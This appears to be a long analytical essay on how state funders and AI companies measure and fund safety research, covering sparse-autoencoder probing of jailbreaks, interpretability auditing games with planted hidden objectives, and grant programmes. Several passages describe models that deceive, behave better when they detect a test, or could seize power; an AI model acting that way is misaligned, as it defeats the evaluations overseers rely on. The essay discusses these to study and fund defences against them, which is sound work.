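Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, but in 2025 it gave basic research on them less priority after a disappointing practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the test in a series of research notes. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They wanted a task that was objectively measurable, mattered to other people and might suit autoencoders.

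Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They compared a simpler tool, a linear probe, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. They expected probes limited to a few meaningful features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

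The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The test was arguably too narrow. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, while an autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues still considered autoencoders promising for investigating mysterious failures, a use that is much harder to score. Autoencoders had helped them notice that formatting differences, such as brackets at the end of a prompt, were giving away the answers in their data. They also admitted that the model might not represent harmful intent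 as a single concept, in which case an autoencoder could work as intended and still do worse than a probe.

The case that this was a sound correction is stronger, partly because teams were already competing on a metric, reconstruction accuracy. That was a poor measure, and the new test replaced it with one closer to a real use. The team had also chosen a task on which it expected autoencoders to do well. Besides that result, it cited other negative findings and the shortage of convincing successes.

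Another study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at tasks such as spotting poor data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that they had wanted autoencoders to do better, but had repeatedly been misled by promising results that disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also found that autoencoders performed poorly, recovering only 9 percent of the known features in artificial data built for the test.

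DeepMind's team also stayed in interpretability. It planned to study what changes between versions of a model, what happens inside models built to deceive, and how reasoning models think. The test therefore moved effort between exploratory projects, and there is no sign that it moved effort from safety to capability. The people who designed the test understood the method well enough to judge only one tool by the result. A finance ministry might have judged all of interpretability by it, much as some people feared agencies would misread Pierce's report on machine translation.

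### Interpretability in late 2026

The field still has no settled way to judge an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes an evaluation framework. It separates "pragmatic" research, which aims at useful results on practical tasks, from "ambitious" research, which aims at a complete understanding of how a model works. Targets are much easier to set for pragmatic research.

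*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compared four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, against three scientific standards: whether evidence could prove a claim wrong, whether others could reproduce it, and whether it predicted anything. None clearly met all three standards. Probes came closest, with one clear pass and two "maybe" ratings.

Several newer tests measure whether an explanation helps someone. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or objective, then ask an auditor to find it with and without an interpretability tool. They measure how much more often the auditor succeeds with the tool, for example in six games out of ten instead of four. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and that success may not carry over to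 behaviour that arises naturally.

*Pando* (2026) addresses another problem, that a convincing story about a model may tell an auditor nothing they couldn't learn by questioning it. It trained some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to do so falsely and some to give no explanation. It then scored interpretability methods by how much better they predicted new behaviour than methods that used only the model's answers. A ministry could put such a score in an annual report, and it would be hard to raise just by making the stories more convincing.

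*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends making practical use a standard criterion for the whole field, but still calls conceptual work without an immediate use "valuable and necessary". A funder could easily adopt only the recommendation. Some interpretability research has become measurable safety work since 2024, and a budget for "interpretability" could now go entirely to methods that win auditing games.

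### The dispute over metrics

The best case for measuring safety research is that arguments have predicted results badly. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues found plausible arguments for and against most of the areas of safety research they tested, but these gave little guidance about which benchmarks would track capability. For instance, people could give much the same reasons for working on any kind of robustness to hostile inputs, yet scores on an older test of misleading sentences had an 81.5 percent correlation with general capabilities, while scores on jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Without measurement, research can count as safety work simply because a safety team did it. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding the field, although they accept that speculation can help to identify possible dangers.

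The history of sparse autoencoders supports the case for measurement. Experts found the features convincing, but comparisons with simple methods showed that the features added little on many tasks. Without those comparisons, expert reviewers might have funded the same research for years longer.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the opposing case in 2023. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones while the science is immature. Soares imagines that the world has stopped building more powerful systems and must decide who may continue. One company points out how rarely its model says bad words, another cites tests showing that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AIs solve alignment.

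According to Soares, the proposals would not include the honest answer, that nobody understands these systems well enough. An official who could not say what was missing would find it hard to keep refusing people with money and status who wanted to continue. Soares calls this problem "bureaucratic legibility". Better benchmarks would not solve it if every team could pass them without understanding its model.

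The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Soares objected to treating GPT-4's answers to moral questions as progress on alignment, because they mainly show that a model can predict what people want to hear. Ren and colleagues reached a similar view of the ETHICS benchmark because scores on it correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. Soares also describes two kinds of evidence that officials could use. Several teams might be able to predict a model's strange failures in advance, or to write by hand small programs that do part of what the model does. Pando's predictions are a modest version of the first.

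But Soares thinks that even a theory with an excellent record could fail when a system first has a real chance to seize power, because no laboratory test can fully reproduce that situation. A commenter on the essay replied that the Wright brothers solved steering only after building gliders good enough to test it on. On that view, refusing to build capable systems would also delay the evidence that safety researchers need.

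Statistics partly support Soares. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have to show that a harmful behaviour will not happen, while most AI researchers only have to show that a model can do something. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, it will pass *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive passes, and for one in a million, about 3 million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

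Measurements are much more useful for identifying bad safety research than for certifying that a system is safe. A funder can reasonably drop a method that repeatedly performs worse than a simpler one, but has much less reason to consider a system safe because it reached a target score.

### Repairs and what they leave out

The simplest fix is to have every team apply its safety method to the same model, so that nobody can win by training a larger one. This suits a grant competition, but not a state programme whose main product is a new model each year. Ren and colleagues also doubt that the rule would last. Early research on whether image classifiers still worked on blurred or noisy pictures used scores adjusted for general ability, but later researchers gradually went back to unadjusted scores.

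Reporting the capabilities correlation would at least show a funder which targets a larger model could meet. A funder could also subtract the score that general ability predicts from the model's actual score. In the earlier example, general ability predicted a score of 70 for the larger model, so a score of 70 would count as zero and a score of 74 as four. The prediction would depend on which other models were in the comparison, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

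Better still, designers can sometimes remove ability from the measure itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says that it is 70 percent sure. A common measure, the Brier score, combines this with accuracy. If a model always gives confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, its score is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. One that is 80 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time is worse calibrated but scores 0.07, because it is more accurate. Dropping the score's second term, which depends on accuracy, leaves only the calibration error. Among language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based only on calibration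 error.

Other shortcuts need different fixes. A funder can pair a refusal test with a test of over-refusal, which counts the harmless requests a model refuses. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, so a manager could not easily meet both targets by making a model more cautious. Publishing the scorer's instructions and repeating the test with a second scorer would make it harder to benefit from lenient marking. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting capability, safe behaviour and openness about governance separately, which would stop a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

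All these repairs improve scores for risks that someone has already described, but they do little to encourage the search for new ones. They also tend to concern a model by itself. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that existing benchmarks largely miss how systems behave in use, when people give unclear instructions and change their minds.

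Alignment theory remains the hardest kind of safety research to measure. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant classified the ways in which a measure can fail, and there was no benchmark to score their work against. Eight years later, Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of 373 studies used their four categories to organise possible explanations for failures in AI evaluation. That is decent evidence that the classification was useful, but it appeared long after any grant for the work would have been due for renewal.

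## What state funders of AI safety research have paid for

Alignment theory is hard to measure, but the British government has funded a good deal of it. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched the Alignment Project to fund outside researchers. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026). The fund totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. This counts somewhat against the claim that states favour measurable safety work over exploratory work, although some of the fund's rules fit the claim quite well.

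### How the Alignment Project chose

In its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges these by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. One open question on the list is what to reward when a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts. For example, a trusted forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. An AI system rewarded for accuracy might learn to cause the events it forecasts.

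The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Feasibility and actionability favour work with visible results, since they require well-defined objectives and "clear, tangible outputs". Innovation favours exploration, because proposals must go beyond incremental improvements. A tangible output need not be a score, and a proof or a formal model would presumably qualify. But a proposal for two years of open-ended thinking, with no promised output, would have struggled to meet the criteria.

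Applicants had little room to explain an unfamiliar idea. They had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. The shortlist was scheduled for one week after the closing date, and about seven in eight applications were rejected at this stage. The 101 shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their plans with a "research sponsor" assigned by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and about six in ten succeeded.

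The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set an expected project length of 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones, and planned to use each final report to check whether the team had achieved all the agreed outcomes. In Manso's model, short funding with little tolerance of early failure pushes people towards conventional methods. The rules were somewhat flexible, though, because the institute agreed with each team how often it would report. A sponsor who understood the research could accept a milestone such as "try to prove this, and explain what went wrong if the proof fails".

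### Measurable and exploratory projects

The table classifies six of the 60 projects by the main result proposed in their public descriptions. A project counts as measurable if that result is a test or something that can be scored with an existing test, and as exploratory if it is a theory, model or design with no agreed test of success. The AI Security Institute chose three of the six to illustrate the range of its portfolio. The other three come from announcements by the winners' institutions, ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

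| Project | Main expected result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Benchmarks and tools for models that can tell when people are testing them | Measurable |
| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | Trials of a more predictable way to train models | Measurable |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A design for an AI system that people can inspect more easily | Exploratory |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale and MIT) | A theory of rules and incentives for AI systems | Exploratory |
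| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Stanford) | A general account of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Exploratory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | An account of the data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Exploratory |

The ELLIS project pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its safety scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Better measures of test awareness would make many other safety measurements more trustworthy, so exploratory researchers would have good reason to want this measurable work.

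The precision optimisation project is a borderline case. An optimiser adjusts a model's parameters during training, and researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The easiest thing to measure is whether it trains models faster or better, which is also the part of the project closest to capability research. Whether it can also steer training towards "aligned" solutions is much less settled.

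The Yale and MIT project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who have private information and their own aims. A well-designed auction can give bidders a reason to reveal what an item is worth to them. The project also studies "memory design", since developers can build an AI system to forget something, while employers cannot make their staff forget. In 2026 Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh circulated a related working paper. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* describes its subject as how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims nobody can fully observe. Other economists can check the paper's proofs, but no benchmark can establish whether its assumptions fit real AI systems.

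Four of the six projects are exploratory, but six are too few to estimate the share for all 60, and they are not a random sample. Even if only a third of the 60 were exploratory, a random sample of six would include four or more exploratory projects about 10 percent of the time. The examples do show that a state funder that uses milestones, deliverables and monthly reports can still approve work with no agreed measure of success.

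The grant to LawZero also illustrates how few independent experts the field has. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). This is not evidence of favouritism, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. But a legislator who wanted to know whether the winners deserved their money would struggle to find a well-qualified expert with no connection to any of them.

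### Other people's money, and the second round

The Alignment Project has both state and private backers. They include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. Each could score applications by its own criteria. Canada's safety institute programme, for example, funded two projects at the Alberta research institute Amii (Amii, 2026).

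OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said the money would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. It also argued that outsiders are well placed to pursue conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The British government deserves credit for organising the fund and bringing in partners, but the fund's size therefore overstates how much exploratory research the government was willing to pay for with taxpayers' money.

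In February 2026 the AI Security Institute planned to open a second funding round that summer. By August it had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

The institute had lost some of the people behind the fund by then. In June its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team announced that they were starting a non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from the alignment group Timaeus. Resolution plans to combine theory and experiments, and to use AI systems to speed up both. Its founders wanted a large organisation in which different lines of research could interact. They explained why they had not joined an AI company, but did not complain about government targets or reporting. The departures may help explain why there was no second round, but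 they are weak evidence that officials lost patience with theory.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the full amount is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project divided among 60 teams. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant's conditions concern Resolution's growth rather than its scientific results. A state funder could set similar conditions, but few ministries could defend such a large award to a new organisation after six weeks.

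### The institute's own research

The AI Security Institute's in-house work is much more measurable than the outside projects it funds. The institute's approach centres on testing companies' models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and safety institutes in other countries use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

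In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the cyber abilities of two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Results like these suit a ministry well because a minister could quote the figures in Parliament without explaining the tests behind them.

Access to models, as well as legibility, could explain this emphasis. Companies show the institute unreleased models, so it can run tests that most university researchers cannot, while a mathematician can work on alignment theory almost anywhere. It therefore makes sense for the institute to do the testing itself and pay outsiders for theory. This division is also a version of the separation between teams that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

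But the institute has no legal right to see the models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new ones from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should therefore do more than test models before release. They suggest it help build a British industry for checking AI systems, and develop research on verification with the government's agency for high-risk research. They advise against making it a research funder, because they don't want to overstretch its technical staff and want it to focus on work where it adds something unique. If the government took that advice, some other public body would have to pay for alignment theory.

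The institute's other grants are smaller and more closely tied to practical problems. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, and requires recipients to report against "financial and non-financial performance metrics", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. A separate programme gave 20 teams up to £200,000 each to study risks to infrastructure and society, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Those grants total at most £4 million, so the institute's most theoretical programme was several times larger.

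### Safeguarded AI

Britain's largest investment in the mathematics of safe AI comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament designed ARIA to escape some of the usual pressures on a public agency. The 2022 act that created it lets it give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, and prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

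ARIA's case for its Safeguarded AI programme was that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system will be safe in a critical role. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants work to quantitative safety standards, and ARIA wanted something similar for AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The method has four parts:

1. People, and later AI systems, write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world can behave.
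2. They write a specification of what counts as safe.
3. An AI system produces a controller to do the job, together with a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
4. A computer checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

If the job is to run a power grid, the world model would cover changes in demand, the weather and equipment faults, and the specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to be below one in a thousand. The model may include events that could never happen, but it must include every event that could. If it omits a type of fault, that fault could cause a blackout even though the proof is valid.

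A checked proof is about as easy to assess as a safety result can be, because it passes or fails, but someone has to judge whether the world model is faithful. ARIA also hired mathematicians and computer scientists to invent the languages for writing these models and specifications. They were meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. An official could confirm that such a document existed but would need specialists to judge its quality.

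In September 2026 at least 11 of the theory projects were active and at least seven had closed. One of the active projects was "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", led by the independent researcher David Corfield. "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, had closed, though a closed project may have reached its planned end.

The programme has narrowed. It originally had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. By September 2026 its work covered only tools and applications, and its stated aim was to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical cyber systems and the physical systems they control. It was inviting new proposals on cybersecurity.

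ARIA may have made this change for several reasons. General-purpose AI systems had become much better at mathematics and programming, so ARIA had less reason to develop specialised ones. AI-assisted cyberattacks had become a more urgent threat. Software is also easier to model than a hospital, because its code sets out what it should do. ARIA might equally have wanted results it could show sooner. Only the last reason would be legibility bias, and outsiders cannot use a freedom of information request to find out how much it mattered.

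### The United States and China

The US National Science Foundation started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, funding it jointly with the charity Open Philanthropy. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. Applicants had to define safety for a complete system and show how they would establish it by mathematics or experiment. These requirements allow for theory as well as benchmarks, but they disadvantage researchers who are still working out how to define safety.

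The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does work similar to the British institute's in-house work. It tests companies' models for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nearly all of this is measurable safety work, but testing is the centre's job, so its output cannot show how the government would divide a research budget.

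The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more ambitious about exploratory research. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the centre and the National Science Foundation. But the plan provided no money for the programme. Because robustness is fairly easy to score, an agency could also follow most of the recommendation by paying for tests of resistance to attack. The agencies' awards are better evidence of their priorities than the plan's wording.

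China's National Natural Science Foundation has a major research plan for explainable and generalisable AI, motivated by the view that deep learning is fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on large amounts of data. Research on why neural networks work could be useful to exploratory safety researchers. However, the plan also covers new AI methods and their use in science, so a project may qualify without having much to do with safety. As with safety benchmarks, a programme's title is a poor guide to how much of its money goes to capability research.

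Chinese ministries have also tried to undo some of the damage from counting papers. In 2020 they told universities to stop rewarding people directly for the number of papers they published in indexed journals. They wanted evaluators to judge basic research by a few representative works, and not to use papers as the main test of applied research. This resembles the National Academies' 1999 advice to the US government. The Chinese policy suggests that a state can recognise legibility bias and order its institutions to correct it, although promotion committees may not change their habits.

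### Safety grants and computing budgets

Governments spend far more on AI computing than on safety research. In June 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced an extra £1 billion to increase the country's public computing capacity twentyfold. The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI together total £86 million, less than a tenth as much, and some of that comes from other funders. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's first safety awards were tiny compared with the more than $5 billion that agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, although the mission pays for much besides computing.

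The difference in spending does not by itself show a bias toward measurable work, because a government that valued both kinds of work equally would still spend much more on chips than on theorists. At the price South Korea expects to pay for its GPUs, an average Alignment Project grant would buy about two of them. The same grant could employ a small team of mathematicians for a year or more.

The supply of researchers also limits how much money the field can use. Resolution's founders describe a shortage of experienced people to lead new alignment organisations. The Alignment Project rejected more than 700 applications, which suggests it could have spent more, but the count doesn't show how many of those projects would have been worthwhile. Public computers also have other uses, including science, medicine and safety research.

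It would be better to compare the value of the last pound spent on each. If another £10 million of alignment grants would do more good than another £10 million of GPUs, the government should move money from GPUs to grants. Even then, measurability might not explain the imbalance, since ministers may buy GPUs to attract companies or to depend less on foreign suppliers.

Security spending raises a similar difficulty. The British government announced £621 million in itemised AI allocations in October 2026, including £415 million for security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Of that £415 million, £70 million was for a centre dealing with software vulnerabilities. Such a centre can count the flaws it finds, but criminals and foreign governments already exploit software flaws, which is a good reason to pay for the centre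 whether or not anyone can count its results.

### What would settle the question

The British record shows that state management can leave room for exploratory safety research. The Alignment Project began with £15 million, worth about $20 million, which was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

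A weaker version of the claim could still be true. States may fund some exploratory work but less than its value warrants, or start programmes and fail to continue them. The missing second round and the change in Safeguarded AI are consistent with this weaker version, but each has other plausible causes.

The list of winners cannot show whether reviewers treated exploratory proposals fairly. Suppose a funder received 600 exploratory applications and 200 measurable ones, and funded 40 of the exploratory and 20 of the measurable. Two-thirds of the grants would be exploratory, but only 6.7 percent of exploratory applications would have succeeded, compared with 10 percent of measurable ones.

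Even that gap might be fair if the exploratory proposals were worse. To check, an investigator would need the reviewers' scores and comments for the rejected applications. If, among proposals with similar scores for scientific importance, those that promised more countable results were funded more often, that would be much stronger evidence of legibility bias. The investigator could then follow both groups for several years to see whether the proposals that promised more countable results led to better research.

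The Alignment Project's files could also show whether its procedures changed the research before it began. The 101 shortlisted teams each submitted a short proposal and then, after four weeks with a sponsor, a full one. If the full proposals had more benchmarks and fewer open questions, the pressure toward measurable work would have come from the help applicants received as well as from the final selection. The files would not include researchers who decided not to apply after reading the words "clear, tangible outputs".

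## Whether company laboratories favour measurable work less

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, gave the classic reason to expect companies to spend too little on basic research. A company pays the whole cost of a discovery but usually keeps only part of the benefit, because competitors can learn from the result and use it too. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its result is worth $30 million in total to everyone who uses it. If the company can keep only a fifth of that value, it would get $6 million, so it turns the project down, although society would have gained a net $20 million.

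Uncertainty makes the problem worse because nobody can tell in advance which products basic research will improve. Nelson therefore expected firms with many products to have the most reason to pay for it. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not depend on profit, should pay for a good deal of research. In the early 2020s the US federal government funded about 40 percent of the country's basic research, more than any other funder, while companies funded about three-quarters of all research and development.

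On this argument, a state should be better suited than a company to support exploratory safety work. If a company paid for research that worked out why models sometimes deceive people, rival developers and the public would also benefit, and the company would struggle to charge them for it. Companies would then favour measurable work more than states do, not less.

### Benefits that a company cannot keep

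*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, only the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can prevent some of these accidents by training the model on more safety data, and it recovers part of the cost through the fees it negotiates. But the fees do not fully reward it for the benefit to everyone else, so it may invest too little in safety.

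The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and safety in it is easy to measure. In simplified form, a business's costs fall with the amount of safety data, *n*:

cost = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and β is how quickly that extra cost falls with more data. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the extra cost. The provider may underinvest even though it could chart that improvement.

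Underinvestment is therefore a different problem from legibility bias. A company neglects research when it cannot keep the benefits, whether or not it can measure the results. It may pay to pursue an unmeasurable hunch about how to train models if it can keep the hunch secret. Companies could neglect alignment theory because rivals can copy it once it is public, and states could neglect it because officials struggle to report its results.

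The argument is also about who should pay for research, not who should manage it. A government could accept it and still fund research run by companies, universities or non-profits.

### What companies report

Investors also want numbers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the filing did not yet include third-quarter results, but that Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the quarter. That was 45 percent more than in the previous three months, which Mowshowitz did not consider good growth. Few ministries answer to people so impatient for results. The filing also showed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Planned spending, like the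 Genesis Mission's computing capacity, is an input that is easy to report.

Safety is harder to present to investors. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. But in the same filing, Anthropic reported delaying releases so that safety measures could keep up and called itself "first and foremost a research lab", as the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

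A company's managers can sometimes ignore this pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep control through a special class of shares. They could then fund an interpretability team for decades without anyone else's approval. In Honig's study of aid, agencies with secure political support had less need to defend themselves with numbers, and the same may be true of founders with secure control. But the research would still depend on the founders' priorities, and their successors may have different ones.

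### OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's interpretability group

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn, citing unnamed sources, reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. In October 2024 OpenAI also closed a team that advised on its readiness for very powerful AI.

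Even as written, the pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured and none of what it acquired later. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, that amount would be only 5 percent of the total after a year. Outsiders also could not check whether the team was getting its share.

OpenAI promised long-term support to a largely exploratory safety programme, then abandoned it in less time than many state grants last. Product deadlines seem a likelier cause than a wish for better safety scores, since the team lost out mainly in the competition for chips. In terms of the multitask model, capability research displaced safety research. OpenAI still supported safety research, and it later paid for a fifth of Britain's alignment grants.

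Anthropic's interpretability group is the main counterexample. Chris Olah, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, lists Olah among the OpenAI staff who had worried about "industrial capture" of AI. The group's early work analysed toy models with no more than two layers, which had no commercial use. It did not publish a large set of features from one of the company's commercial models until May 2024. A state funder with three-year grants might have had to judge the group just before that result.

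In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Nobody had an agreed test for "most problems", so the goal has the same weakness as a ministry's demand for a full explanation of a frontier model by a fixed date. A company can manage exploratory research by milestones too, although Amodei was free to drop the goal without explaining why to a legislature.

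Two companies are too few to generalise from, but they show that private ownership is compatible with both outcomes, and that much depends on whether the people who control the chips believe in the research.

### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to assign each paper to one of eight topics from its title and abstract.

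Company researchers contributed to 383 of the safety papers and university researchers to 795. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received half the credit. On that basis, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' output and 12 percent of the universities'.

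The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and left most research on ethics and bias to universities. They published very little about what happens after people start using a model. After dividing credit for joint papers, the study found nine company papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, compared with 53 university papers on each topic. These gaps are larger than the difference in total output would suggest, since the universities published only two to three times as many papers on generative AI overall.

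Legibility bias does not explain this neglect very well, because anyone with the data could count a chatbot's wrong medical answers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Companies hold most of the records of how people use their models, but a paper about harm could help someone sue them. A state laboratory would have less reason to avoid the subject, unless the harm came from the government's own system.

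The figures are weaker evidence about exploratory work, because the study's alignment category includes research on deceptive models but also research on making models more helpful, which companies can score and sell. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. A company could therefore publish a lot on alignment while doing little exploratory work.

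Publication counts also miss research that companies keep private. Google DeepMind's paper output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps for competitive reasons. If a company withholds its capability research and publishes its safety research, safety will make up a larger share of its papers than of its work. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, used a language model to classify laboratories' research titles by topic. According to the analysis, DeepMind should not be compared directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an index of papers is not the same as a company's website, and DeepMind's safety share is the better guide to how researchers spend their time.

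### How companies divide their computing power

Internal accounts would avoid some of these problems. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Gan notes that this figure relies on "best-effort" labels for a single week.

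Even a small share of a company's research spending can be a large sum. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Gan calculates from the company's filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to things other than serving paying customers, such as research, internal use and free users. If half of that 73 percent was for research, and 6 percent of the research was on safety, the safety computing cost about $120 million a quarter, more than three times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the safety computing was for exploratory work.

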